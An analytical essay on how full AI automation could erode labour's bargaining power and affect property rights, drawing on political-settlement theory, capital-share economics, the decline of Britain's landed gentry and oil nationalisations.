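# Private Property and Political Settlements When Labour Loses Its Bargaining Power

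## Property, political settlements and what gives labour its power

Property is a claim to a thing that other people respect. A landlord, a pensioner with a few shares and a worker waiting for last month's wages all hold claims that stronger people could ignore, and for much of history stronger people did ignore such claims. Economists and political scientists have several explanations for why the strong so often respect them anyway. In many of these explanations, the strong need the people who hold the claims. For example, a king who takes everything from the farms has less to eat the next year, and an employer who cheats the workforce risks a strike.

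Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question of what happens when people's labour is no longer needed. Under full automation, meaning that machines do all economically valuable work at least as well and as cheaply as people, most people could refuse to work without anyone losing much. Laws, title deeds and constitutions would still exist, but those with power might no longer have a reason to honour them.

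### Owning a thing and controlling it

"Property" can mean legal ownership or effective control, which usually go together but sometimes don't. Legal ownership is a claim to an asset that a state or court recognises on paper, and effective control is the practical ability to use the asset, take its income and keep others away from it. The economist Yoram Barzel makes this distinction in *The property rights model* (2012), where he uses "legal rights" for what the state assigns to a person and "economic rights" for the ability to enjoy a piece of property.

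Suppose a woman in Lisbon owns 60% of the shares in a mining company abroad, but the mine's managers take orders from a local general. They sell the ore cheaply to his friends and pay no dividend, and when she votes to dismiss them, they stay in their jobs. The share register still lists her as the owner, and a court might confirm it. She has legal ownership, but the general has effective control, only because the managers obey him and not her.

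Her certificate is probably still worth something, though. *Barzel on Property Rights* (Foss, 2007) quotes Barzel's definition of an economic right as the value a person places on being able to use or trade an asset, given what that person believes is possible. If the shares would sell for $100 million in a stable country, and buyers see a one in ten chance that the general loses power and his successor gives her the mine back, the certificate might sell for about $10 million, or less if buyers dislike risk or expect a long wait. The discount roughly measures how little people trust the enforcement.

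In *Economic Property Rights*, Barzel and Allen likewise treat the strength of a property right as the probability that the owner's choice will take effect. Legal rights usually help, but they are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A thief can drive a stolen car, and someone with every legal right to walk through Central Park at eleven at night may still be robbed. Barzel and Allen note that squatters are less secure than legal owners because they expect less help from the police and the courts. The missing deed matters only because it makes officials less likely to use force on the squatters' behalf.

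Lawyers have some reason to dislike this vocabulary. In *The Meaning of Property Rights*, Cole and Grossman complain that economists define property rights inconsistently and in ways that conflict with judges' use of the term, and that policy built on such definitions could go wrong. A judge would not say that the general has a *right* to the mine. Speaking of ownership and control avoids most of this dispute, because it doesn't require calling a successful theft any kind of right.

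### Political settlements and holding power

If a deed works because police and judges act on it, we need to explain why they do. Much of the theory of institutions takes this for granted. In *Political Settlements and the Governance of Growth-Enhancing Institutions*, however, the economist Mushtaq Khan (2010) argues that how far any rule takes effect depends on how hard the groups that lose by it can resist. A law that grants tenants half the harvest, for example, has a real effect only where tenants can make trouble for a landlord who ignores it.

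Khan calls the larger arrangement a political settlement, meaning a distribution of power among groups, together with the institutions and benefits that those groups accept because of that distribution. "Institutions" here means rules, written or unwritten, that decide who gets what. The benefits must roughly match each group's power, because a strong group that gets too little will fight to change the rules until it is satisfied or gives up. The arrangement must also produce enough output and stability for that particular society to carry on.

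Khan uses the game of chicken to explain power. Two drivers race towards each other, each wanting the other to swerve, and both lose badly if neither does. The game has more than one stable outcome, and which one the players reach depends on who can hold out. Khan therefore defines "holding power" as the capability of a person or group to engage in conflicts and survive them. It combines the ability to impose costs on others with the ability to absorb the costs that others impose. Suppose a dockers' strike costs a port $1 million a day, the port has reserves for thirty days and the strike fund lasts twenty. The dockers can do a great deal of damage but will probably still give in first.

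Tim Kelsall defines a settlement differently, reserving the term for an agreement among powerful groups that ends a conflict. Khan (2018), in *Power, Pacts and Political Settlements*, replies that an agreement only declares what the parties intend and doesn't explain why they keep to it. For Khan, a settlement is the continuing result of how a large number of organisations interact, and it can change without anyone breaking an agreement. Khan lists new technology and the unemployment of groups that used to have work, such as coalminers, among the causes of such a change. A union's defeat in a strike may therefore reveal a loss of power that had been going on for years.

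Khan's version seems the better tool for studying automation, because the fear is that the distribution of power will change while every document stays in force. But if an analyst infers a group's power from the benefits it receives, benefits will always match power and no evidence could show the theory to be wrong. Khan concedes that finding the turning points is at first a matter of judgement, and that orders which look calm can turn out to be fragile. Tunisia's did after the street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire in 2010. To predict anything with the theory, an analyst needs a measure of power that doesn't depend on the outcome.

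Khan also argues that in rich countries, power largely follows the incomes that formal rights and institutions generate. These states can enforce formal rules fairly well because the people whom the rules favour also have the means to defend them. In developing countries, the formal economy is too small for that, and networks of patrons and clients hold much of the power. For most people in a rich country, formal income means a wage, so on Khan's reasoning, the loss of wages would remove part of what supports the formal rules.

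### What people can withhold

A group's bargaining power is what it can obtain because others would lose if it refused to cooperate. One can at least try to estimate that loss in advance. If the other side gets *V* with the group's cooperation and *R* from its best alternative, it loses *V* − *R* when the group refuses, and it will not give up more than that to avoid the refusal.

Suppose a bakery clears $1,000 a day, before wages, with its bakers at work, and would clear $400 with frozen dough and temporary staff. Together the bakers can hold out for up to $600, and how much of that they get depends on things like their savings and the owner's. If the owner then finds a machine that would clear $900 a day after its own costs, the ceiling drops to $100, even though the bakers work as well as before and the town eats as much bread. Under full automation, the owner would clear at least as much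 without the bakers as with them (*R* is at least as large as *V*), so the ceiling is zero. Bargaining power therefore depends on how hard a group is to replace, which is different from how much its work matters. It also depends on acting together, which is most of the case for unions, because a single baker who walks out costs the owner very little.

People can withhold four things from those who employ or govern them: work, military service, taxes and consent.

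People can withhold military service and taxes as well as the work just described. The stakes are higher with military service, because a ruler whose soldiers refuse to fight may lose a war, and one whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd may be overthrown. People withhold taxes by hiding income, moving abroad or earning less. Where a government relies on taxing wages, anyone who stops working also stops paying tax, so automation would remove both work and taxes at once. The government would then mainly tax the owners of the machines, which would presumably make them more important to the treasury and everyone else less so.

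Consent takes two forms, the vote and the revolt. A vote can remove a politician from office, but only if the loser actually leaves, which depends on officials and soldiers accepting the count. A revolt causes disorder and damage, and its chances depend a good deal on how many troops will shoot. Consent therefore depends on the other three, and on military service above all. It still has some value without them, but a population that keeps the vote after losing everything else has less power than its formal rights imply.

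The four need not disappear together. Machines might take over office and warehouse work long before anyone trusts them to police a city, or a country might automate its army before its hospitals. The order matters because a group that has lost one kind of leverage can secure new rules while it still has another kind to threaten with.

Some claims don't seem to rest on the harm their holders could do. Barzel and Allen have a third category, which they call natural rights, for what people believe is due under God, nature or the norms of their society. Their example is same-sex marriage. The couples who wanted to marry were few and had little effect by themselves, and the law changed after many other people came to see the matter as one of justice. This is evidence against a theory in which only threats count. But those other people had votes, jobs and money, so the couples were in effect relying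 on their supporters' power. The case doesn't show what conviction would achieve in a society where hardly anyone has such power.

### How far AI replaces paid work in late 2026

AI is far from automating all work, but it is getting closer fast for some kinds. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI built, tests AI agents on real freelance jobs such as architectural drawings, data analysis and video animation. Its 240 projects cover 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, according to *Remote Labor Index* by the research group Epoch AI. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The best agent scored 2.5% at the test's release in October 2025 (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in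 Digital Labor Automation*) and 16% eight months later (The Decoder, *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*). The index covers only jobs that a person can do at a computer and hand over as a file, which excludes work such as nursing and plumbing. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that even a high score would not mean that machines had taken over a whole digital profession, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Epoch AI has also tested AI on its own staff's duties. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the best models met 65% of the criteria for human employees, and that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that two newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and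 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the employee standard. But Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, from its October test, because a model could do it acceptably most of the time and Epoch had begun to hand it over. For now, most workers who refuse to work can still impose a loss, but that loss is shrinking as AI takes on more tasks.

### Two questions and three answers

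If the loss shrank to nothing, would owners keep their wealth? And would people without wealth keep their claims, such as a public pension, hospital treatment and a vote that counts? The two questions could have different answers. Owners might keep everything while everyone else's claims lapse, or a state might seize the machines and pay the whole population a stipend. The second question concerns many people even in a rich country. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, and 42% held no stock in 2022, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*.

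Much of the disagreement is about whether legal owners would keep effective control of their property. Trammell and Patel reason as if they would, and conclude that ownership will matter more than ever. Nearly all income would go to capital, and without heavy taxes on it, nearly everything would end up with those who were richest at the transition or with their heirs. Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that ownership will protect nobody, because a state could reassign the shares in a database and the same AIs would carry on with the same work. A third view is that courts, legislatures and tax systems will adapt to keep both kinds of claim in force, as they have after earlier upheavals in who does the work.

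## Which owners gain when machines replace workers

Even if courts kept enforcing every share register and title deed as they do now, automation would make some owners far richer than others, because it changes how much ownership earns compared with work and which kinds of property earn anything. Someone with a stake in a chip factory would probably fare very differently from someone with a small house in Kansas City.

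### How income moves from work to ownership

Economists split national income into a labour share, which goes to workers, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of everything else used in production, from scissors to data centres. In rich countries the capital share has historically stayed between 20% and 40%, according to Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, even as capital per worker grew enormously. The usual explanation is that machines need people to run them. A carpenter gets little from a third hammer, so as hammers become more plentiful, each one earns less for its owner, and carpenters become scarce relative to hammers.

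How fast the return falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap workers for equipment when prices change. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is 2. If σ is constant, and workers and machines each earn what one more of them would add to output, then increasing capital per worker by a factor of *k* multiplies the ratio of capital's income to labour's income by *k*^((σ − 1)/σ).

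For example, suppose capital starts with one third of income, so that the ratio of capital income to wages is 0.5, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.05 and capital's share to about 5%. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is ½, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, to about 1.58, and capital's share rises to about 61%. If the number of workers and the technology stay the same, these assumptions also determine total wages and owners' total income.

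| Elasticity | Capital's share after the rise | Total wages, compared with the start | Owners' total income, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.0 times | 0.2 times |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 61% | 1.7 times | 5.4 times |
| Infinite | 83% | unchanged | 10 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, owners end up with ten times as many machines as before but only a fifth of their earlier income. Workers gain in every row except the last, where machines substitute perfectly for people. In that case, a wage can't exceed the cost of a machine that does the same work, so owners get all of the growth. If technology then makes the machine cheaper, the wage falls too.

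Most evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They use this finding to dispute Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They argue that Piketty was wrong about the past because capital lost much of its value and raised wages as it accumulated. But robots that run without workers would push the elasticity above one, and accumulating capital would then no longer limit inequality in this way.

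### How unequal it could get

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

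People own different mixes of assets, though. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to building or running computers and robots. Company shares do much better in this scenario, and the richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorer half own 1%. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

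Trammell and Patel don't expect the rich and the poor to earn the same return, because some of the best investments are open only to large investors. Privately held firms had 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and have 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute most of the change to the growing importance of technology that a firm has to keep secret. A big fund can send experts to examine such a firm before it invests, while a small saver has to guess, and so offers less for the shares. Extreme inequality would also weaken the reason for listing on a stock exchange, since the public would have little money to invest. They concede that AI might counter this by making it easier to value secretive firms or to pool small savings.

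Inheritance would matter more too. At present, each generation can earn wages, save some of them and own capital by the time it retires. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend almost entirely on how much the parents have and how much of it they pass on. Rich families have often declined because an heir squandered the money. In an automated economy that heir's children could hardly earn it back, so Trammell and Patel expect families to make more use of trusts that pay out slowly and keep the capital out of heirs' reach. Poor countries would face a similar problem. They have caught up by importing machines and employing underused workers to run them, but if labour adds little, their incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

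The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may well raise the capital share but doubts that it would reach 100%. One route to 100% is perfect substitution of capital for labour, which Albrecht thinks makes labour worthless however much capital there is. That seems too strong. Workers still get 17% of income in the last row of the table, and their share vanishes only if capital keeps growing or machines keep getting cheaper.

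Albrecht's main objection is to the other route, in which labour keeps some value but capital grows without limit. People save only if the return covers the loss of value in what they own and pays them perhaps 3–5% a year for waiting. AI hardware loses value fast because next year's model makes it obsolete, so the same rapid progress that lets machines replace people also makes capital more expensive to hold. If hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, a new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Capital stops growing once the return falls below that, perhaps with the capital share at 70% or 80%.

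This is a good argument against treating 100% as the default, but it offers workers less comfort than it might seem to. If capital stops growing because land or energy runs short, the income goes to the owners of land and energy, not to workers. Natural resources now earn about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel suppose that this share would approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever filled the world. The 33% hurdle also looks high mainly by present standards, since they expect returns in an automated economy to be many times higher than 5%. Albrecht is more convincing about the decades before any such endpoint, when labour still earns something and a tax on capital could lower wages by discouraging investment.

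The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, doubts that labour income will shrink at all. ITIF (2026) expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier technological changes, and advises governments not to redesign their taxes around a decline. This forecast depends on people continuing to find work that machines can't do as cheaply. It could be right for quite a while, but it is little help in understanding full automation.

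### Workers can get richer and weaker at once

A falling labour share need not make workers poorer if the economy grows enough to make up for it. Tabarrok (2026), in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, calculates how far the share could fall. In the baseline without AI, output per person grows by 2% a year and workers get 60% of it. If AI raises growth to 5%, the economy is about 34% larger after ten years than it would have been, and the labour share can drop to about 45% before workers as a whole lose anything. At 10% growth, it can drop to 28%.

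Tabarrok then asks how much governments would have to transfer to workers to make up any shortfall. In a scenario modelled on the views of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, machines displace three quarters of labour income and the labour share falls to 22.9%, but growth reaches 10% a year, and the shortfall is 5.3% of national income. In a scenario modelled on the views of the economist Daron Acemoglu, AI barely raises growth and takes only a few points off the labour share, but the shortfall is still 2.7%. The case that sounds most alarming for workers therefore needs a transfer only about twice as large as the mild case does. Tabarrok adds that these are totals, and that workers in particular occupations could lose badly while workers as a whole break even.

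But owners may be able to afford a transfer without anyone being able to make them pay it. In the table's row with an elasticity of 2, a strike by every worker in the economy would initially cut output by 89%. After the tenfold rise in capital, total wages are about 70% higher, and the same strike would cut output by 62%. That is a larger loss in absolute terms, but the machines running alone would now produce about 11% more than the whole economy did at the start with everyone at work. The owners could therefore wait out the strike in comfort. In Khan's terms, their holding power has grown much faster than the workers' ability to hurt them.

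With an elasticity of 0.5, by contrast, output without workers is zero both before and after, and the strikers keep all their leverage. The elasticity therefore determines both how income is divided and how much labour can threaten, but the two don't move together, and there is a range in which workers gain income and lose power. Replacing wages with transfers would widen this gap between income and power, because people who receive transfers have nothing to withhold that is comparable to a worker's labour.

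### Whether old money would own the new machines

Trammell and Patel expect the owners who gain from full automation to be mostly people who are already rich when it arrives. One argument for this is that it has always been hard to buy talent with money. An investor who wants to build rockets has to find engineers, judge which ones are excellent and which are only confident, and persuade them to leave work they may care about more than pay. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX got much further.

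AI would let money buy results more directly than it ever has. Anyone with enough computers could run a thousand copies of a system that does excellent research, and none of the copies would quit to start a rival. People without money would lose their main way of overtaking those who have it, which is to be unusually good at something. Trammell and Patel argue that the new fortunes of founders and early employees stop old investors from taking all of the growth, and that this source of turnover would disappear once the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns.

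This describes what happens after full automation. It is a much weaker guide to who will own the machines when full automation arrives, because in the years before that, some people still have rare skills to sell and can build companies faster than the old rich can buy them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks the old rich would do badly in that period, even with peace and the rule of law, and gives the landed aristocracy of the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. Aristocrats held most of the wealth and controlled the government when it began, but within one or two centuries they were at best a minor force.

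Beren explains this partly by a change in what capital was. A field's yield changed little, and its owner knew how much rent a tenant could pay. Only the person who wanted to build a cotton mill on the same field might have known what the mill would earn, so the landlord charged an ordinary rent and the mill owner kept the rest. Most of the growth then went to new firms in new industries, so a family that spread its money across all the established businesses of 1780 would still have missed most of it.

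Beren points out that newcomers who capture some of the growth in every round of investment will gradually dilute the original owners, even if those owners get richer every year. The size of the newcomers' share matters more than Beren allows. If newcomers take a 1% stake in each round, the original owners still hold half of everything after 69 rounds, which could take centuries in an economy that doubled every few years. If newcomers take a 50% stake, the original owners are down to about 3% after five rounds. Beren guesses that incumbents capture less than half of new value in today's economy, and the argument depends heavily on that guess. Beren also expects many of the newcomers to be AI systems with their own assets, but the arithmetic is the same for human founders.

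### What happened to Britain's landowners

The British evidence mostly supports Beren's view of the outcome. As late as 1880, fewer than 5,000 landowners held more than half of all the land. Yet *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2008) reports that in one sample of founders of large industrial firms, only 2.3% came from the peerage and gentry, while 85% came from the middle class. Peers and gentry were about 1.4% of the population, so their share of founders was higher than their share of the population but very small relative to their wealth.

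Landowners' share of the largest fortunes also fell. Doepke and Zilibotti cite the historian W. D. Rubinstein's count of people who died with more than £1 million, in which landowners made up 95% of the total between 1809 and 1858 but 7% between 1900 and 1939. The historian F. M. L. Thompson later attacked Rubinstein's use of the wills, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but only a very large error would erase a fall of that size. Other figures show that the average gentleman's estate was more than three times as large as the average merchant's or industrialist's in 1810, but 16% smaller by 1875.

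Doepke and Zilibotti propose that landed aristocrats did not invest in industry because their tastes did not suit it. Many economic models predict that they would have invested, because where borrowing is hard, the people who already have money get the first chance at any new investment. In Doepke and Zilibotti's model, parents shape their children's preferences to suit the life they expect the children to lead. A future craftsman faces years of poorly paid training before earning well, so his parents teach him patience and hard work. An heir to farmland will receive much the same rent at 25 as at 60, so his parents teach him to enjoy leisure. Over generations the classes' preferences diverge, which matters little in a stagnant economy but a great deal once there are factories to invest in.

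A fair amount of evidence suggests that landowners were impatient. The middle classes bought most of the government's bonds in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, while landowners bought very few, though the bonds were safe and required no knowledge of machinery. Landowners who went into industry tended to build a mill and lease it out. Many borrowed against their estates to pay for marriages and lavish living, and one observer in 1847 thought that mortgages covered between half and two thirds of English land.

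The law made things worse because most large estates were under entail, which barred the current owner from selling or dividing them. Heirs who wanted to move into railways could mortgage the land but often couldn't sell it until Parliament gave them a general right to sell in the 1880s. It is hard to say how much of the decline came from taste and how much from entail, but taste probably mattered, since a family with rents to spare could have bought the bonds without selling any land.

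When the sales came, they were large, though historians disagree about how large. David Cannadine, whom Doepke and Zilibotti quote, ranks them with the Norman Conquest and the dissolution of the monasteries as transfers of land. In 1921 the trade paper *Estates Gazette* announced that about a quarter of England and Wales had changed hands in four years. *England Changing Hands* (2016) puts that at six to eight million acres, which is roughly a quarter of the farmland, not of all land. Thompson gave the figure scholarly backing, and Nairn repeats it from him in *Landed England*. Rothery, in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*, gives six million acres as the accepted estimate, but for the longer period from 1910 to 1921. John Beckett and Michael Turner have challenged the accepted view, and Thompson replied in the same issue of the *Agricultural History Review*.

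Official tenancy figures provide a rough check. In a written answer to Parliament, the agriculture minister John Hare said that at least four fifths of farmland in England and Wales was rented in 1914 and about two thirds between the wars (Hansard 1958). The share owned by the farmers who worked it therefore rose by at least 13 points, from at most 20% to about 33%. Rothery says that most gentry estates on the market went to their existing tenants. If that held for landed estates in general, the figure of a quarter looks too high. It could still be right as a measure of turnover if much of the land passed between landlords or speculators resold it, but it would then overstate how much land landlords as a class gave up.

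The dispute matters less to Beren's argument than it might appear, because merchants and industrialists had overtaken the gentry in average wealth by 1875, more than forty years before the great sales. Their fortunes outgrew those of the landowners without any confiscation, while most landowners still had their estates.

Losing the lead did not make the landowners poor, either. Rothery traced what 250 landowners from 124 gentry families in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire left when they died between 1870 and 1935. The average was around £78,000, a large fortune at the time, and it held up through a long farming depression, mainly because families moved money out of land and into safer investments. The sample leans towards the richer gentry. Until 1926 the wills also left out most land held under family settlements, so a family that freed its land from a settlement and sold it could look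 richer than before when it was not. Still, many of these people evidently adapted rather well. *England Changing Hands* recounts that Thompson described the sales as a "self-liquidation" that made landowners harder for radical politicians to target. Beren would accept most of this and expects something similar for humanity, which could live far better than now while its share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

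### Buying into the new capital

An obvious reply to Beren is that modern owners can buy shares. A squire in 1800 had no practical way to buy a small share of every cotton mill in Lancashire, whereas an American with a pension plan may own a little of several thousand companies. If Doepke and Zilibotti are right that the aristocrats failed because they were impatient, this reply is even stronger, since investing in an index fund takes very little effort or self-discipline.

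Early industrialists also needed less outside money than AI founders do. Beren describes both the industrial and AI revolutions as needing a lot of capital, but Doepke and Zilibotti, following the historian Joel Mokyr, say that most early industry needed fairly little and that founders could expand out of savings and profits. Mill owners therefore didn't have to sell shares to landowners. Building advanced AI takes data centres that few founders could pay for themselves, so they have to sell part of the company to people who already have money. This seems the best reason to think that large fortunes will carry over into an AI economy, though it would be weaker if AI firms became profitable enough to pay for their own growth.

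Beren argues that an index fund holds established companies, while in a period of upheaval most of the growth comes from companies that don't exist yet or haven't listed. This limits the fund in an ordinary pension plan more than it limits a sovereign wealth fund or a billionaire's family office, which can buy into private firms early. Small investors get some indirect exposure when a listed company owns part of a private one, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, but Trammell and Patel think this only partly makes up for being excluded from private markets.

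The aristocracy may be a poor guide to what happens to billionaires but a better one to what happens to ordinary homeowners. Like an entailed estate, a family house is a large asset that is hard to divide or move and often carries a mortgage. Its value depends on the old economy. Trammell and Patel note that the price of a median American house, $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, and that people who buy city houses are paying largely to be near other people. If those people no longer have jobs to go to, being near them could be worth much less.

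Even the owners who do buy in may control less than they think. Investors with diversified holdings have little reason to study any one company closely, and its managers know far more about it than they do. Beren expects this knowledge gap to widen once AI systems run firms faster than any shareholder can follow, in industries that no shareholder understands. Shareholders would then legally own the firms but have little effective control over them.

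## When taking property pays a ruler

Britain's landowners lost their lead without anyone confiscating their estates. The owners of automated factories could lose their lead much faster if a government seized the factories, so their safety depends partly on whether the government would profit from doing so. In economists' models of rulers who care only about their own income, owners are safe to the extent that seizing their property destroys output.

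### Why a ruler leaves people something

In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, but most people there apparently still preferred him to White Wolf, a bandit who robbed a place and moved on. Olson (1993) explains why in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit would get whatever he left, and people who expect to be robbed produce little. A "stationary bandit" settles down, keeps other thieves out and takes only part of each harvest. He collects more in the long run, because people who keep some of their output have a reason to produce it. He also gains by providing public goods. If he gets a third of any increase in output, he will keep spending on irrigation, for example, until the last dollar adds only three dollars to the harvest.

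Suppose a ruler taxes output at rate *t*, and output is proportional to (1 − *t*)^*e*, where *e* measures how strongly output falls as producers keep a smaller fraction of it. If output without any tax would be *Y*, the ruler collects *t*(1 − *t*)^*e* × *Y*. Raising the rate slightly gives him a larger share of output, which adds (1 − *t*)^*e* × *Y* to revenue per unit of increase in *t*. It also shrinks output, which subtracts *et*(1 − *t*)^(*e* − 1) × *Y*. Revenue peaks where these two effects are equal, which is when 1 − *t* = *et*, so the rate that maximizes revenue is *t* = 1/(1 + *e*).

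| *e* | Revenue-maximising rate | Output, compared with no tax | Ruler's take, as a share of untaxed output | What producers keep, as a share of untaxed output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 67% | 53% | 13% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | nothing |

A self-interested ruler leaves something to the producers in the top row because they would produce much less if the ruler took everything. Those in the bottom row produce the same amount however much the ruler takes, so the ruler takes all of it.

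The formula shows the direction of the effect better than it predicts any actual rate. Usher (2014), in *How High Might the Revenue-maximizing Tax Rate Be?*, points out that economists usually measure *e* near the rates people already pay. If a rise from 30% to 34% shrinks taxable income from $100 billion to $95 billion, *e* is 0.875 and the formula gives a best rate of 53%. But *e* may be quite different at a rate of 80%. A constant, positive *e* also implies that revenue falls to zero at a rate of 100%, which nobody has established. Usher collects estimates of the revenue-maximising rate that range from 25% to 100%.

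A voting majority can tax owners too. *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson, 1996) proves that a majority acting in its own interest takes less than an autocrat would, because its members also earn market income and lose some of it when output shrinks. If the majority earns a large enough share of market income, it redistributes nothing to itself.

Automation could undo this. In the formula with *e* = 1, if the majority pays all the revenue to itself and earns 40% of market income, its best tax rate is about 17%. The rate rises to 44% if the majority earns 10% of market income, and to 50%, the autocrat's rate, if it earns nothing. People who have lost their wages and own very little would therefore have much the same incentives as an autocrat when taxing the income from other people's machines.

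### Whether to tax or to seize

A ruler can also take the asset itself. Let *t* now be the share of its output that the treasury already gets in tax, and *s* the share that would survive a change of owner. Ignoring the costs of seizure, taking the asset pays when *s* is greater than *t*. Suppose a factory produces $100 million a year and pays 30% of that in tax. If the managers left after a seizure and output fell to $60 million, the ruler would still gain $30 million a year. If the tax rate were already 70%, he would lose $10 million a year. The ruler also has to subtract the costs of soldiers, lawsuits and lost trade, as a share of the original output, from *s*.

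The ruler's time horizon matters as well. Olson argues that a ruler gains by confiscating any asset worth more than the tax it will yield during his time in office. If we ignore interest, a mine worth $200 million that pays $10 million a year in tax is safe from a ruler who expects to last thirty years, but not from one who expects to last five. Taking one mine also frightens the owners of the others into investing less, which gives a ruler with a long future another reason to hold back.

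He would therefore like to promise never to confiscate anything. The promise helps only if it is a credible commitment, meaning that others believe it because breaking it would hurt him more than keeping it. Olson doubts that an autocrat can make one, since no judge in the country can overrule him and nobody knows who will succeed him. According to Olson, no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers has respected its subjects' property throughout. By contrast, people in secure democracies set up trusts for their great-grandchildren, which suggests that they expect the law to outlast any particular government.

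### Borretti's case against the owners

Olson's ruler limits what he takes because people would respond to being robbed. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues, in effect, that AI removes this reason. Borretti reasons that under full automation the owners of the machines contribute nothing to production, because AI systems run the companies too. Unlike the old aristocracies, they also don't supply the state with officers or officials. Their wealth consists of legal claims that only the state enforces. They have no army, because a state that forbids companies to own fighter jets won't let them own autonomous weapons.

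This might not matter in peacetime, but in a war for survival the state wants the planes and factories, and the owners complain and sue. Borretti expects the state to arrest them and take their assets, as states have done to powerless rich people before. The AI that runs an arms manufacturer then answers to a board of generals and members of Congress. It goes back to building missiles because it is aligned, which here means that it does what the owners recognised by the state intend.

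Countries with secure property rights have done better than countries without them, which suggests that seizure doesn't pay. Borretti replies that secure rights helped because people had to be motivated. Engineers and investors put in less effort if they expect the state to steal the results, whereas an aligned AI works just as hard. In the terms used above, *s* is 1, so seizure brings in more than any tax rate below 100%. If *e* is also 0, the state doesn't need to seize anything. It can set the tax at 100%, leaving owners with legal title to shares that pay them nothing.

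But *s* and *e* measure different things, and the argument depends on both. A data centre might run equally well under a new owner while private investors everywhere stop paying for new ones. The state then has to replace the investors as well as the managers. Perhaps AI could help it do that, but an AI that obediently runs an existing factory replaces only the managers.

The value of *s* also depends on whom the AI obeys. If it obeys whoever the share register lists as owners, a government that can edit the register controls it. If it obeys only a founder who holds the passwords, or if the company can delete the model before soldiers arrive, a seizure might yield only idle chips. Companies and governments will settle this when they design the systems, probably long before any crisis.

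Borretti concedes that an economy where people keep productive niches alongside AI might outperform one run by AI alone. This could follow from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain by specialising even when one is better at everything. In that case, owners and workers would still have something to withhold. Borretti would welcome a rigorous argument that this is likely but hasn't yet found a convincing one.

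### Oil fields that changed hands

Oil is a decent test of whether property keeps producing without its owners, because an oil field can't leave the country and many governments have taken one. Governments nationalised foreign-owned oil companies 73 times between 1960 and 2002, according to a VoxEU summary by the economists Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin. Most nationalisations took place in the 1970s, when oil prices were very high, and they almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s.

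Nationalising oil companies is odd, because a government could instead raise taxes on them and keep their expertise. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) treats nationalisation as inefficient and explains why it happens anyway. The two sides could agree on a tax that rises with the oil price, but the government would be both a party to that contract and its only enforcer. It keeps the agreement only as long as it values future production more than what it could seize today, and a high oil price makes the immediate gain larger. The paper's data also show that takeovers were more likely in countries where political institutions put fewer checks on the government, and within a given country when those checks had weakened.

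The tax-or-seize rule suggests another reason why prices mattered. *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi 2014) cites research showing that many oil contracts made no provision for price changes, so the companies kept a disproportionate part of any jump in revenue. The state's share, *t*, therefore fell as the industry became more valuable.

Mahdavi also compares Iran with Saudi Arabia. Between 1930 and 1950, the British side consistently got more of the profits from Iranian oil than Iran did, while Saudi Arabia and the American side split theirs almost equally. Iran nationalised its oil in 1951, and Saudi Arabia did so in 1974. Mahdavi attributes the difference to a sense of unfairness. Financial incentives could also explain it, because a state with a small share has more to gain by taking the rest. Two countries are too few to show which motive mattered more.

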